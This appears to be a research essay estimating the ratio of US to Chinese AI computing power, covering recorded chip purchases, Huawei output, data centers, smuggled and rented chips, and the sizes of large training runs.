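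The imports estimate puts the Chinese share at nearly twice that. The most recent chips have gone disproportionately to the United States, so the estimate's later end date can't explain the difference. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's data, puts the American share of new computing power at 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Some of the difference comes from the smaller Chinese chipmakers, which raise the ownership estimate from 6 to about 7 percent when included. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips would bring it to 10 percent. The two datasets would agree if Chinese import records capture most of the smuggling, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

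Banyan Hill also reports that China received 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number over the period, but less than 10 percent of the computing power. The average chip sent to China was about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. Chip counts therefore make the compute gap look much smaller than it is.

Pilz and colleagues cataloged individual AI supercomputers, so their shares depend on which systems they could find. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on clusters through July 2025, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little. China's 15 percent share could still be too high, because the catalog is missing American systems too. The catalog is useful for studying how large single systems have become, but it is the weakest of the three for comparing national totals.

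The Chinese government publishes totals of its own, in units that need converting. A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article points to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which gives the country's AI computing power at the end of 2025 as 1.59 million petaflops, or 1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second. The figure comes without the precision of the arithmetic, and this changes the answer by a factor of two. An H100 performs 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and half as many in 16-bit:

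- If the official total is in 8-bit operations, it equals about 800,000 H100e.
- If it is in 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e.

The 8-bit reading would put China's total below the count of legal purchases and Huawei chips alone. The 16-bit reading is more likely to be right, because it is close to the 1.4 million H100e that ChinaTalk finds for legal and domestic chips together. Other official figures use a different precision. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a 2025 target of 300 exaflops in 32-bit arithmetic for all national computing capacity. Treating that target as AI capacity in 8-bit operations would give about 150,000 H100e, which is far too low.

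### What peak operations leave out

All these figures are based on peak arithmetic speed, which is a fair measure for training, where chips mostly do arithmetic on large blocks of data. When a model answers a user, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new piece of text, so memory speed often limits how fast the model can respond.

Nvidia designed the H20 with this in mind. It has 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is so fast that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for serving users. Counting each H20 as one H100 would add nearly 1.3 million H100e and more than double China's recorded stock. The standard unit badly understates how useful the chips bought in 2024 are to Chinese companies that mainly serve customers.

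By contrast, the unit probably overstates the usefulness of Huawei's chips. A 910C is rated at 0.77 H100e, five times the H20's rating, but ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes it as slightly worse than an H20 for training. Counting each 910C as an H20 would cut China's recorded stock by about 400,000 H100e, or a third. Much of the problem is software. Leading AI developers have used Nvidia's programming tools for years, while Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese equivalents as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The 910C may become more useful for training if its software improves.

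These corrections apply only to China's side of the ratio. The memory on American chips has also improved, and Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, puts both countries' chips on one scale. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when running AI agents. Each request in the test workload comes with about 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. The score depends on the size and speed of the memory, the connections between chips and support for low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia's GB300, from the Blackwell generation, scores eight times as high as an H200, a much larger advantage than it has in peak 8-bit arithmetic.

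Epoch AI hasn't published a US-China split, but judging by its worldwide figures, the share of the world's capacity for running agents that China gets from legally bought and Huawei-made chips probably fell by more than half in the year to mid-2026. Worldwide, that capacity grew 4.6-fold over the year. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips, which Nvidia can't legally sell in China, provided 73 percent of it and 50 percent of the world's peak arithmetic. On the estimates above, with each year's Huawei output spread evenly over the year, the number of legally bought and Huawei-made chips in China grew by only about 40 percent, from 2.8 million to just under 4 million. For China's share to fall by only half, the new chips would have to be more than three times as good at running agents as the old ones. They probably aren't, since half of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 are of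 a type with only half the 910C's memory speed.

Because China had so many H20s, counting memory makes the compute gap in mid-2025 look smaller than it does in H100e, but it makes the gap grow faster afterwards. The index ignores how mature a chip's software is, and when Epoch AI tested the index with the Chinese model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. The past year was also unusual, as Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next generation to improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

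The size of Nvidia's lead over Huawei also depends on the unit of measurement. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia's output in 2026 would be about 200 times Huawei's in arithmetic performance but 71 times in memory bandwidth.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Huawei is building a data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks it building by building in satellite images. Land clearing began in October 2023. The first AI building was running by June 2025 with 19,000 H100e. A second was running by May 2026 and a third by August 2026, which brought the site to 81,000 H100e, about four times its capacity 14 months earlier.

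Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains how Epoch AI estimates the number of chips at the site without seeing them. The analysts count and measure the cooling equipment on each building, calculate how much heat it can remove, and infer the electrical power from that. They then use the timing of Huawei's sales to estimate which chips are inside, and arrive at about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. The capacity of the site's substation and backup generators provides a check on the power estimate. The method could overstate the site's computing capacity, because it wouldn't detect that a building with cooling equipment was short of chips.

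The largest American site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts it at 1.11 million H100e in August 2026, so Horinger has about 7 percent as much compute.

| August 2026 | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Colossus 2 relative to Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100e) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 14 |
| Power for computing equipment (MW) | 170 | 946 | 5.6 |
| H100e per MW | 480 | 1,180 | 2.5 |
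| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion | 5.6 |
| Cost per H100e | $79,000 | $32,000 | 0.4 |

The gap is fourteenfold because Colossus 2 uses 5.6 times as much electricity and its Nvidia chips perform 2.5 times as many operations per megawatt. If Huawei built a site with as much electrical power as Colossus 2, it would cost about the same but have only 40 percent of the computing power, even if its Ascend chips performed as rated. Huawei would need about 1.4 million 910Cs to match Colossus 2, more than twice as many as it made in 2024 and 2025 combined.

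The comparison exaggerates the national gap if Chinese companies spread their chips over more, smaller sites than American companies do. It also shows how far chip counts exceed working capacity. The Ascend chips Huawei made through the end of 2025 total about 710,000 H100 equivalents. Fourteen months after its first building opened, the Horinger site had about a ninth of that capacity.

### Which way the ratio has moved

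China's stock, counting only legally purchased chips and Huawei's, was about 570,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.17 million a year later. If Banyan Hill's figure for the American share of new chips is right, the American stock grew over the same period from about 4.7 million to 13.6 million H100e, or from about eight times China's stock to about 12 times.

Those numbers count chips by owner for China but by location for the United States, so the levels could easily be wrong, but the rise in the ratio is less doubtful. To hold the ratio at eight, China would have needed about 460,000 more H100e in 2025 than recorded. Using the top of the interval for Huawei's output that year adds 90,000. Assuming the smaller Chinese makers sold every chip ChinaTalk attributes to them in 2025 adds another 204,000. More than a third of the shortfall would remain, and the ratio would still have risen to about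 nine or ten. Counting each Ascend as fewer H100e would raise it further.

There is less evidence for the years before 2024, but it supports the same conclusion. China's share of the computing power Nvidia sold fell from about a fifth in the year of the H800 to about a twentieth in the year of the H20. Huawei's 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 made up for only part of that drop.

A rise from eight to 12 is large for one year, but it adds less than two months to the capability lag. This estimate uses the formula from the previous section, with compute growing 5x a year and methods improving 3x. Counting only chips legally sold to China or made there, the ratio has been rising since at least 2024, so premise 1 holds only if smuggled and rented chips grew fast enough to offset this rise.

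## Smuggled and rented chips

On the official record, China was about 460,000 H100e short of what it needed in 2025 to keep up with the growth of American compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers supplied 480,000 H100e that year, close to the size of the shortfall, although the true figure could be less than half or more than twice that estimate. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, probably in larger quantities than they smuggle, but there is very little evidence of how many they rented in earlier years.

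### Counting smuggled chips from both ends

Smuggled chips are usually sold legally at first. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged Greg Lui, who owns the supplier Earthmade Computer, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, the conspirators allegedly bought servers using false documents about who would use them, shipped them to Malaysia and Singapore, and re-exported them to China. One shipment of 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, allegedly went to Kuala Lumpur before reaching a Chinese buyer. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so dealers there advertise them fairly openly.

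Epoch AI estimates the total twice, once from chips that leave the legal supply chain (diversion) and once from chips on sale in China (resale). Almost every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

Epoch AI collected allegations of chip diversion from indictments and news investigations covering 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two cases make up almost 90 percent of that. In the larger one, prosecutors allege that employees of the American server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e, to a front company. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100e.

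Courts haven't yet ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers there. Epoch AI therefore discounts the alleged amounts, then scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists detect about 25 percent of diverted compute, with a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent (a note in the same report gives 10 to 60 percent). The 25 percent is a judgment, influenced by detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The detection rate affects the estimate more than any other assumption, since the same cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a rate of 10 percent as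 at 80 percent. Epoch AI estimates that about 530,000 H100e were diverted, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimates the number of resold chips by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in mid-2024. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers that year and 20 to 200 in 2025, each generally selling between 204 and 12,000 chips per year. It then adds a small amount for chips that bypass dealers. The resulting estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a wide interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million because both the number of dealers and their sales are uncertain.

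Epoch AI combines the estimates from the two sides, giving more weight to diversion because its cases come with specific quantities. It estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than either side's own, which is reasonable only if the two sides' errors are mostly unrelated, and the two sides do overlap somewhat. For instance, the Financial Times found over $1 billion of smuggled chips on sale between April and July 2025, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of those came from the Supermicro scheme.

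Smuggled compute tripled between 2024 and 2025, but the number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000. Most of the growth came from better chips. By 2025, about half of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200s or B300s, and a B200 provides about as much compute as 2.5 H100s.

### Other evidence on smuggling

Two earlier estimates are lower. Grunewald and Fist, at the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk counted those chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) and simulated smuggling in 2025 separately.

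| Estimate | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

(Epoch AI's medians for the two years don't add up to its median for the total, because medians of skewed distributions generally don't.)

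The three estimates are within each other's intervals, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS figure, and the resale part of Epoch AI's estimate uses the CNAS method and some of its numbers. The estimates are also sensitive to single discoveries. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public.

Trade records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro case's price per H100e, the $3.2 billion gap for this one country would buy about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's total. Mismatched trade records can have innocent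 causes, such as goods that travel through a third port. But the direction of this mismatch fits smuggling, because smugglers have more reason to hide restricted chips from Malaysian customs than from Chinese customs.

Counts based on individual shipments are far lower. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth a total of $13.4 million. It counted only chips that the available documents named explicitly, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. In November 2026, Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, traced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Smugglers can evidently move Nvidia's largest systems, but one rack is too little evidence to estimate how many.

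The Information reported that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved around 240,000 chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s, worth at least $7.5 billion. Reuters couldn't verify this, according to Outlook India. If this is true, it could push the estimates up, because that network alone would have moved more than a third of Epoch AI's median total and more than twice the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Megaspeed.

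Official Chinese statistics don't help much in estimating how many chips were smuggled. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a national total of 788 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic by June 2025, which is about 800,000 H100e. By then China had already acquired roughly 900,000 H100e from legal purchases and Huawei alone, so the official total must leave out some chips, perhaps because they weren't running yet.

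### Renting chips abroad

Ho's guess covers rented chips as well as owned ones. Renting was legal until the November 2026 rule began to require licenses for large-scale rentals, even when the data center was in the United States. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home.

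Tan gives several examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud provider. Those chips equal about 37,500 H100e in computing power, so it would take 27 such deals to reach a million H100e. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Some data centers in the region have reserved much of their compute for Chinese customers under five- to seven-year contracts.

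Chinese companies can probably use these chips for large-scale training, and Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly done so. ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data to and from China, but during training, chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building, so the distance to Beijing hardly matters. A reader of the ChinaTalk article suggests that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

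In ChinaTalk, Aqib Zakaria estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100e remotely, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. He used tender documents and news reports to assign a range of possible sizes to each known project. The largest uncertainty among these is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. Zakaria then applied a multiplier to account for unreported rentals, and calls the result "the mother of all uncertainties". The multiplier is a guess, as is Epoch AI's detection rate.

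*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives much wider bounds of 670,000 to about 9 million H100e. The lower bound is the sum of reported rentals. The upper bound starts with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide and subtracts chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, and chips that American AI labs use. That leaves about 9 million H100e available for rent. Chinese companies can't be using all of it, because businesses everywhere rent from the same providers. King thinks the real figure is probably near 670,000, if the reports are accurate.

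Malaysia's data center capacity allows a rough check of ChinaTalk's estimate. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. If that half ran only chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, it would hold about 830,000 H100e. The real number must be lower, since data centers also run older chips and ordinary web services. The capacity figure is also from November 2026, at least six months after ChinaTalk's estimate. A million H100e worldwide is therefore possible, but only if AI uses a very large share of that Malaysian capacity or Chinese companies rent many chips in other countries.

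### Taking rented chips off the American total

When Oracle rents a chip to ByteDance, ownership counts still credit it to Oracle, so adding it to the Chinese total means subtracting it from the American one. Epoch AI points out that of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, all but Meta rent out part of it.

The number of rented chips to subtract from the American total depends on what that total covers. If it covers chips owned by American companies, every chip they rent to China should be subtracted, wherever it is. If it covers chips located in the United States, only the chips that Chinese companies rent there should be subtracted. Neither total includes chips owned by Malaysian or Japanese providers, so those don't need to be subtracted.

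Counting rented chips as Chinese instead of American changes the Chinese total much more than the American one. Even if Chinese companies rented all one million H100e from data centers in the United States, the American stock at the end of 2025 would fall by less than 8 percent, from 13.6 million to 12.6 million H100e. Adding the same million to China's owned and smuggled chips raises the Chinese total by more than half.

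Some chips on the Chinese side may also be counted twice. Megaspeed rents out compute and allegedly smuggles hardware. If some of its missing chips are in another Southeast Asian data center serving Chinese customers, they could appear in both Epoch AI's smuggling estimate and ChinaTalk's rental estimate.

### Two routes to 2.8 million

ChinaTalk estimates that 460,000 H100e were bought legally, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 made in China and 1.03 million rented. The total is 2.8 million, with a 90 percent interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

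The next day, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino, that also came to 2.8 million. Corvino started from the work that Chinese AI systems do instead of the chips they run on:

1. Serving users takes 237,000 H100e running continuously. This covers chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, surveillance and more.
2. Chips assigned to that work are busy about 55 percent of the time, so it requires 431,000 H100e.
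3. Training requires another 128,000 H100e, for a total of about 558,000.
4. At any moment, about 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are doing anything, so the total is 2.8 million.

The training figure starts from the 2.79 million H800-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. Corvino raised that by half, suspecting that Chinese labs underreport their compute, and estimated how many runs of various sizes Chinese developers carry out each year.

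Zakaria and Corvino didn't compare numbers until both had finished, so neither could have adjusted an estimate to fit the other's. But the agreement depends almost entirely on step 4, where Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible. Using 10 percent gives a total of 5.6 million and using 30 percent gives 1.9 million, so the estimate could have been made to match nearly any count in that range.

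Step 4 also seems to correct for idle chips twice. It divides 558,000 H100e by the share of chips in use, but the 558,000 already include chips that sit idle part of the time. At an average moment, 237,000 chips are serving users and, if the year's training is spread evenly, about 34,000 are training models. Dividing the sum, 271,000, by 20 percent gives 1.4 million, half of Corvino's total.

Finally, the two totals may not cover the same chips. Corvino's 20 percent covers chips China has bought, while more than a third of Zakaria's total is rented. Without rented chips, Zakaria's count is 1.8 million. The two methods are independent, but their agreement is weak evidence that 2.8 million is right.

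### China's share by year

The table combines these estimates with the recorded chips from the previous section. It uses Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100e for the world stock at the end of 2025. Dividing by the 2.6-fold growth assumed for 2025 gives 7.7 million a year earlier, and subtracting estimated sales of 4.9 million in 2024 gives 2.8 million at the end of 2023.

| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
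|---|---|---|---|
| World stock (H100e) | 2.8 million | 7.7 million | 20 million |
| Legally bought or made by Huawei | 218,000 | 569,000 | 1,173,000 |
| Smuggled (Epoch AI) | near zero | 159,000 | 663,000 |
| Rented (ChinaTalk) | unknown | unknown | 1,026,000 |
| China's share, recorded chips only | 7.8% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Share with smuggled chips | 7.8% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| Share with smuggled and rented chips | unknown | unknown | 14.3% |

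The "near zero" for 2023 is an assumption. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until October of that year, so they had little reason to smuggle. A CNAS analysis from late 2023 also found relatively little smuggling. The 2023 column leaves out any Ascend chips that Huawei sold before 2024. The table also leaves out the smaller Chinese chipmakers in every year, and including them would add about one percentage point in 2025. ChinaTalk's rental estimate dates from the spring of 2026, so it may be too high for the end of 2025.

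With smuggled chips included, China's share barely changed in 2025, instead of falling by a fifth. The ratio of American to Chinese compute shows a similar pattern. It is 7.8, 6.5 and 7.4 at the end of the three years, using the same American stock as before (about 1.7 million, 4.7 million and 13.6 million H100e). If only recorded chips are counted, the ratio rises from about 8 to 12.

Epoch AI's uncertainty affects the level of the share more than its direction if its estimates for both years err the same way, as they would if, for example, its detection rate were wrong. At the low end of its intervals, the share falls from 8.2 to 7.3 percent in 2025, and at the high end it rises from 12.8 to 13.8 percent. If the errors run in opposite directions, the share could have fallen from 13 to 9 percent or risen from 8 to 13 percent.

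The change since 2023 is harder to judge because the world total for that year is a very rough estimate. If the true total was 2 million H100e instead of 2.8 million, China's recorded share was 11 percent, and its share has fallen since then even with smuggled chips included.

### The missing baseline for rented chips

Chinese companies were renting some chips early on. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* describes how iFlytek, a Chinese voice recognition company, rented A100s that the October 2022 controls barred it from buying. Google and Microsoft offered Chinese customers access to Nvidia chips outside China, according to Osawa and Holmes's *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*. Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese companies exploiting sanctions loophole by accessing GPUs in the US* reports that ByteDance rented chips in the United States from Oracle.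 None of these reports gives the number of chips.

Including smuggled and rented chips, China's share was 14.3 percent at the end of 2025. For the share to have been that high a year earlier, Chinese companies would have needed to be renting about 370,000 H100e at the end of 2024. If they were renting fewer, China's share rose during 2025.

Chinese companies probably did rent fewer than 370,000 H100e in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reports, from Taiwanese trade data that someone posted on X, that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. That would buy about 260,000 H100e at $25,000 per H100, a typical price in Epoch AI's smuggling cases. Malaysia therefore imported fewer than that in 2024, and some of those chips served other customers or went on to China. Chinese companies would have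 had to rent many more chips elsewhere to reach 370,000. But if they rented only King's 670,000 H100e at the end of 2025, the threshold for 2024 drops to about 240,000, and a steady share becomes quite plausible.

The threshold for the end of 2023 is about 180,000 H100e, nearly twice OpenAI's whole fleet at the time, so the share has probably risen since then too. Southeast Asia can't have supplied much of it. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia, a category that includes laptops, were worth $3.4 million in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*.

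China's share could still have fallen between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If smuggling and renting were both at the bottom of their intervals, the share at the end of 2025 was only 10.3 percent, and rentals of about 70,000 H100e would have been enough to match it at the end of 2023. ByteDance and a few other large companies could conceivably have rented that many. If the world had only two million H100e at the end of 2023, 70,000 would be enough even with the median estimates for 2025.

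The effect on the capability gap is small either way. If Chinese companies rented nothing in 2023, the US-China compute ratio fell from 7.8 to about 4.8 in two years. If compute grows 5x and methods improve 3x a year, that drop shortens the lag by about two months. If the companies already rented 100,000 H100e in 2023, the ratio started at about 5.3 and the lag shortens by only two weeks.

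## Compute used to train the largest models

Chinese companies' total compute, including smuggled and rented chips, has probably kept pace with that of American companies since 2023, but their largest training runs have fallen behind. Between late 2021 and early 2025, the largest Chinese runs grew about 3x a year, while the largest runs outside China grew nearly 5x a year. The largest known American run is now about 20 times the size of the largest known Chinese one. However, many American figures are missing or close to guesses, and the gap looks much steadier between each country's most capable models than between its largest.

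### How analysts estimate a training run

The most reliable way to estimate training compute is from the number of parameters in a model and the number of tokens of text it was trained on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. The main training run therefore took about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations.

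The other standard method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's V3 model took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is consistent with the 2.79 million chip-hours mentioned earlier if the chips averaged a plausible 17 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, or equivalently 34 percent of their peak 16-bit speed.

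Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so outsiders can usually apply the first method to them. The leading American labs mostly don't, so estimates for their models rest on much weaker evidence. Epoch AI based its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on comments from Anthropic suggesting that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. This gave a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations, a factor of nine. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations from the likely size of earlier Claude models, but its main table of models lists Opus 4's training compute as unknown.

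Rumors about the size of American models are little help in estimating their training compute. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, repeats a rumor that Anthropic's Mythos has 10 trillion parameters. That is presumably the total, but training compute depends on the number of active parameters, which can be many times smaller. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which only 104 billion are active. Using the total would overstate K3's training compute 27-fold.

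### Epoch AI's study of January 2025

The best evidence on growth rates is a study by Epoch AI, based on a January 7, 2025 snapshot of its database. Epoch sorted models by whether at least one developer was headquartered in China. In each group, it kept the models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when released, then dropped all but language and multimodal models released since 2018. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. The second group covers the whole world outside China, although American companies dominate its frontier.

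Epoch AI then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute, allowing each line to bend or jump once. In the preferred fit, the Chinese line bends in October 2021 and rises 2.9x a year afterward, while the line for other countries rises 4.8x a year throughout. Other reasonable choices give a slower divergence:

| Choice of method | Growth in China | Growth elsewhere | Yearly growth of the ratio |
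|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest models, preferred fit | 2.9x | 4.8x | 66% |
| Ten largest models, best score on the main statistical test | 3.5x | 4.3x | 23% |
| Only the single largest model at each date | 3.1x | 4.2x | 35% |

The first two rows fit the data almost equally well. Epoch AI's rule was to choose the fit with the best score on the main test. If another came very close, it also considered how well each predicted data held back from the fitting. The ratio grew in every version, but its effect on the capability lag varies. Using the earlier growth rates for the lag formula (5x a year for compute and 3x for methods), the lag increases by about two months each year if the ratio grows 66 percent a year, and by less than one month if it grows 23 percent.

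The study also allows a rough estimate of the compute ratio. On the preferred trend, Chinese developers would have needed two years to reach the other group's January 2025 level, which implies a ratio of about eight. Projecting backward gives a ratio of about five in January 2024 and three in January 2023. With the slower divergence in the second row, the ratio rose only from about four in January 2023 to between six and seven in January 2025.

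Epoch AI had no compute figures for 11 important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it inferred their compute from benchmark scores. These estimates are awkward to use in testing Ho's argument, because explaining capability with compute inferred from capability is circular. Epoch AI reports that adding these models made no noticeable difference to the main results, so the problem is probably small.

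### The largest runs since then

A month after the study's snapshot, xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The table lists some of the largest known training runs in each country, along with the most capable models that have a compute estimate. The figures and the descriptions of their reliability come from Epoch AI, except those for the last two Chinese models.

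| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **American** | | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | likely |
| o1 | late 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | speculative |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | likely |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | speculative |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative |
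| Mythos Preview, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | April to July 2026 | unknown | – |
| **Chinese** | | | |
| Doubao-pro | 2024 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | high-precision |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | confident |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | confident |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | likely |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | speculative |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | likely |
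| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | calculated, main run only |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.0 to 2.1 × 10²⁵ | calculated from assumed data |

The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes from multiplying the 49 billion active parameters by the 33 trillion tokens that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports. The low figure for Kimi K3 assumes it was trained on as much data as Kimi K2, and the high figure assumes as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

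The largest known training run in each country is more than a year old. China's is Doubao-pro, a 2024 ByteDance model whose training compute Epoch AI estimated from its parameter count and dataset size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took less than half as much compute, and Kimi K3 would have needed about 40 trillion training tokens to match Doubao-pro. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known US run in September 2026, 14 months after its release.

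American labs have probably trained models with more compute than Grok 4 since then without saying so. If a lab used 200,000 H100s, an eighth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, for three months at 17 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, as in DeepSeek's V3 run, it would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as many as Grok 4's training used. At 40 percent, it would perform 1.2 × 10²⁷, almost 50 times Doubao-pro's total. American labs easily had enough chips for runs of this size, but this calculation doesn't show that any lab did one.

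Growth has also differed a lot among Chinese labs. The compute used in DeepSeek's main training runs grew nearly threefold between V3 and V4-Pro, or about 2x a year, which is slower than the Chinese trend in Epoch AI's study. Moonshot's grew three- to sevenfold in the year between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

Even so, if the assumption about its data is right, Kimi K3 used at most about as much training compute as GPT-4 did 40 months earlier. Yet scaling01 estimates that K3 scores about 30 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A Chinese lab can evidently be more than three years behind in the size of its training runs but only months behind in capability, because it uses much newer training methods.

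### The ratio counted two ways

The US-China ratio of training compute depends on which models represent each country. The table compares the largest known runs at three dates, then the most capable models.

| Date | Largest known runs | Ratio | Most capable models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 and Doubao-pro | 1.6 | o1 and DeepSeek-R1 | 10 |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 and Doubao-pro | 20 | GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B Thinking | 14 |
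| July 2026 | Grok 4 and Doubao-pro | 20 | Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | unknown |

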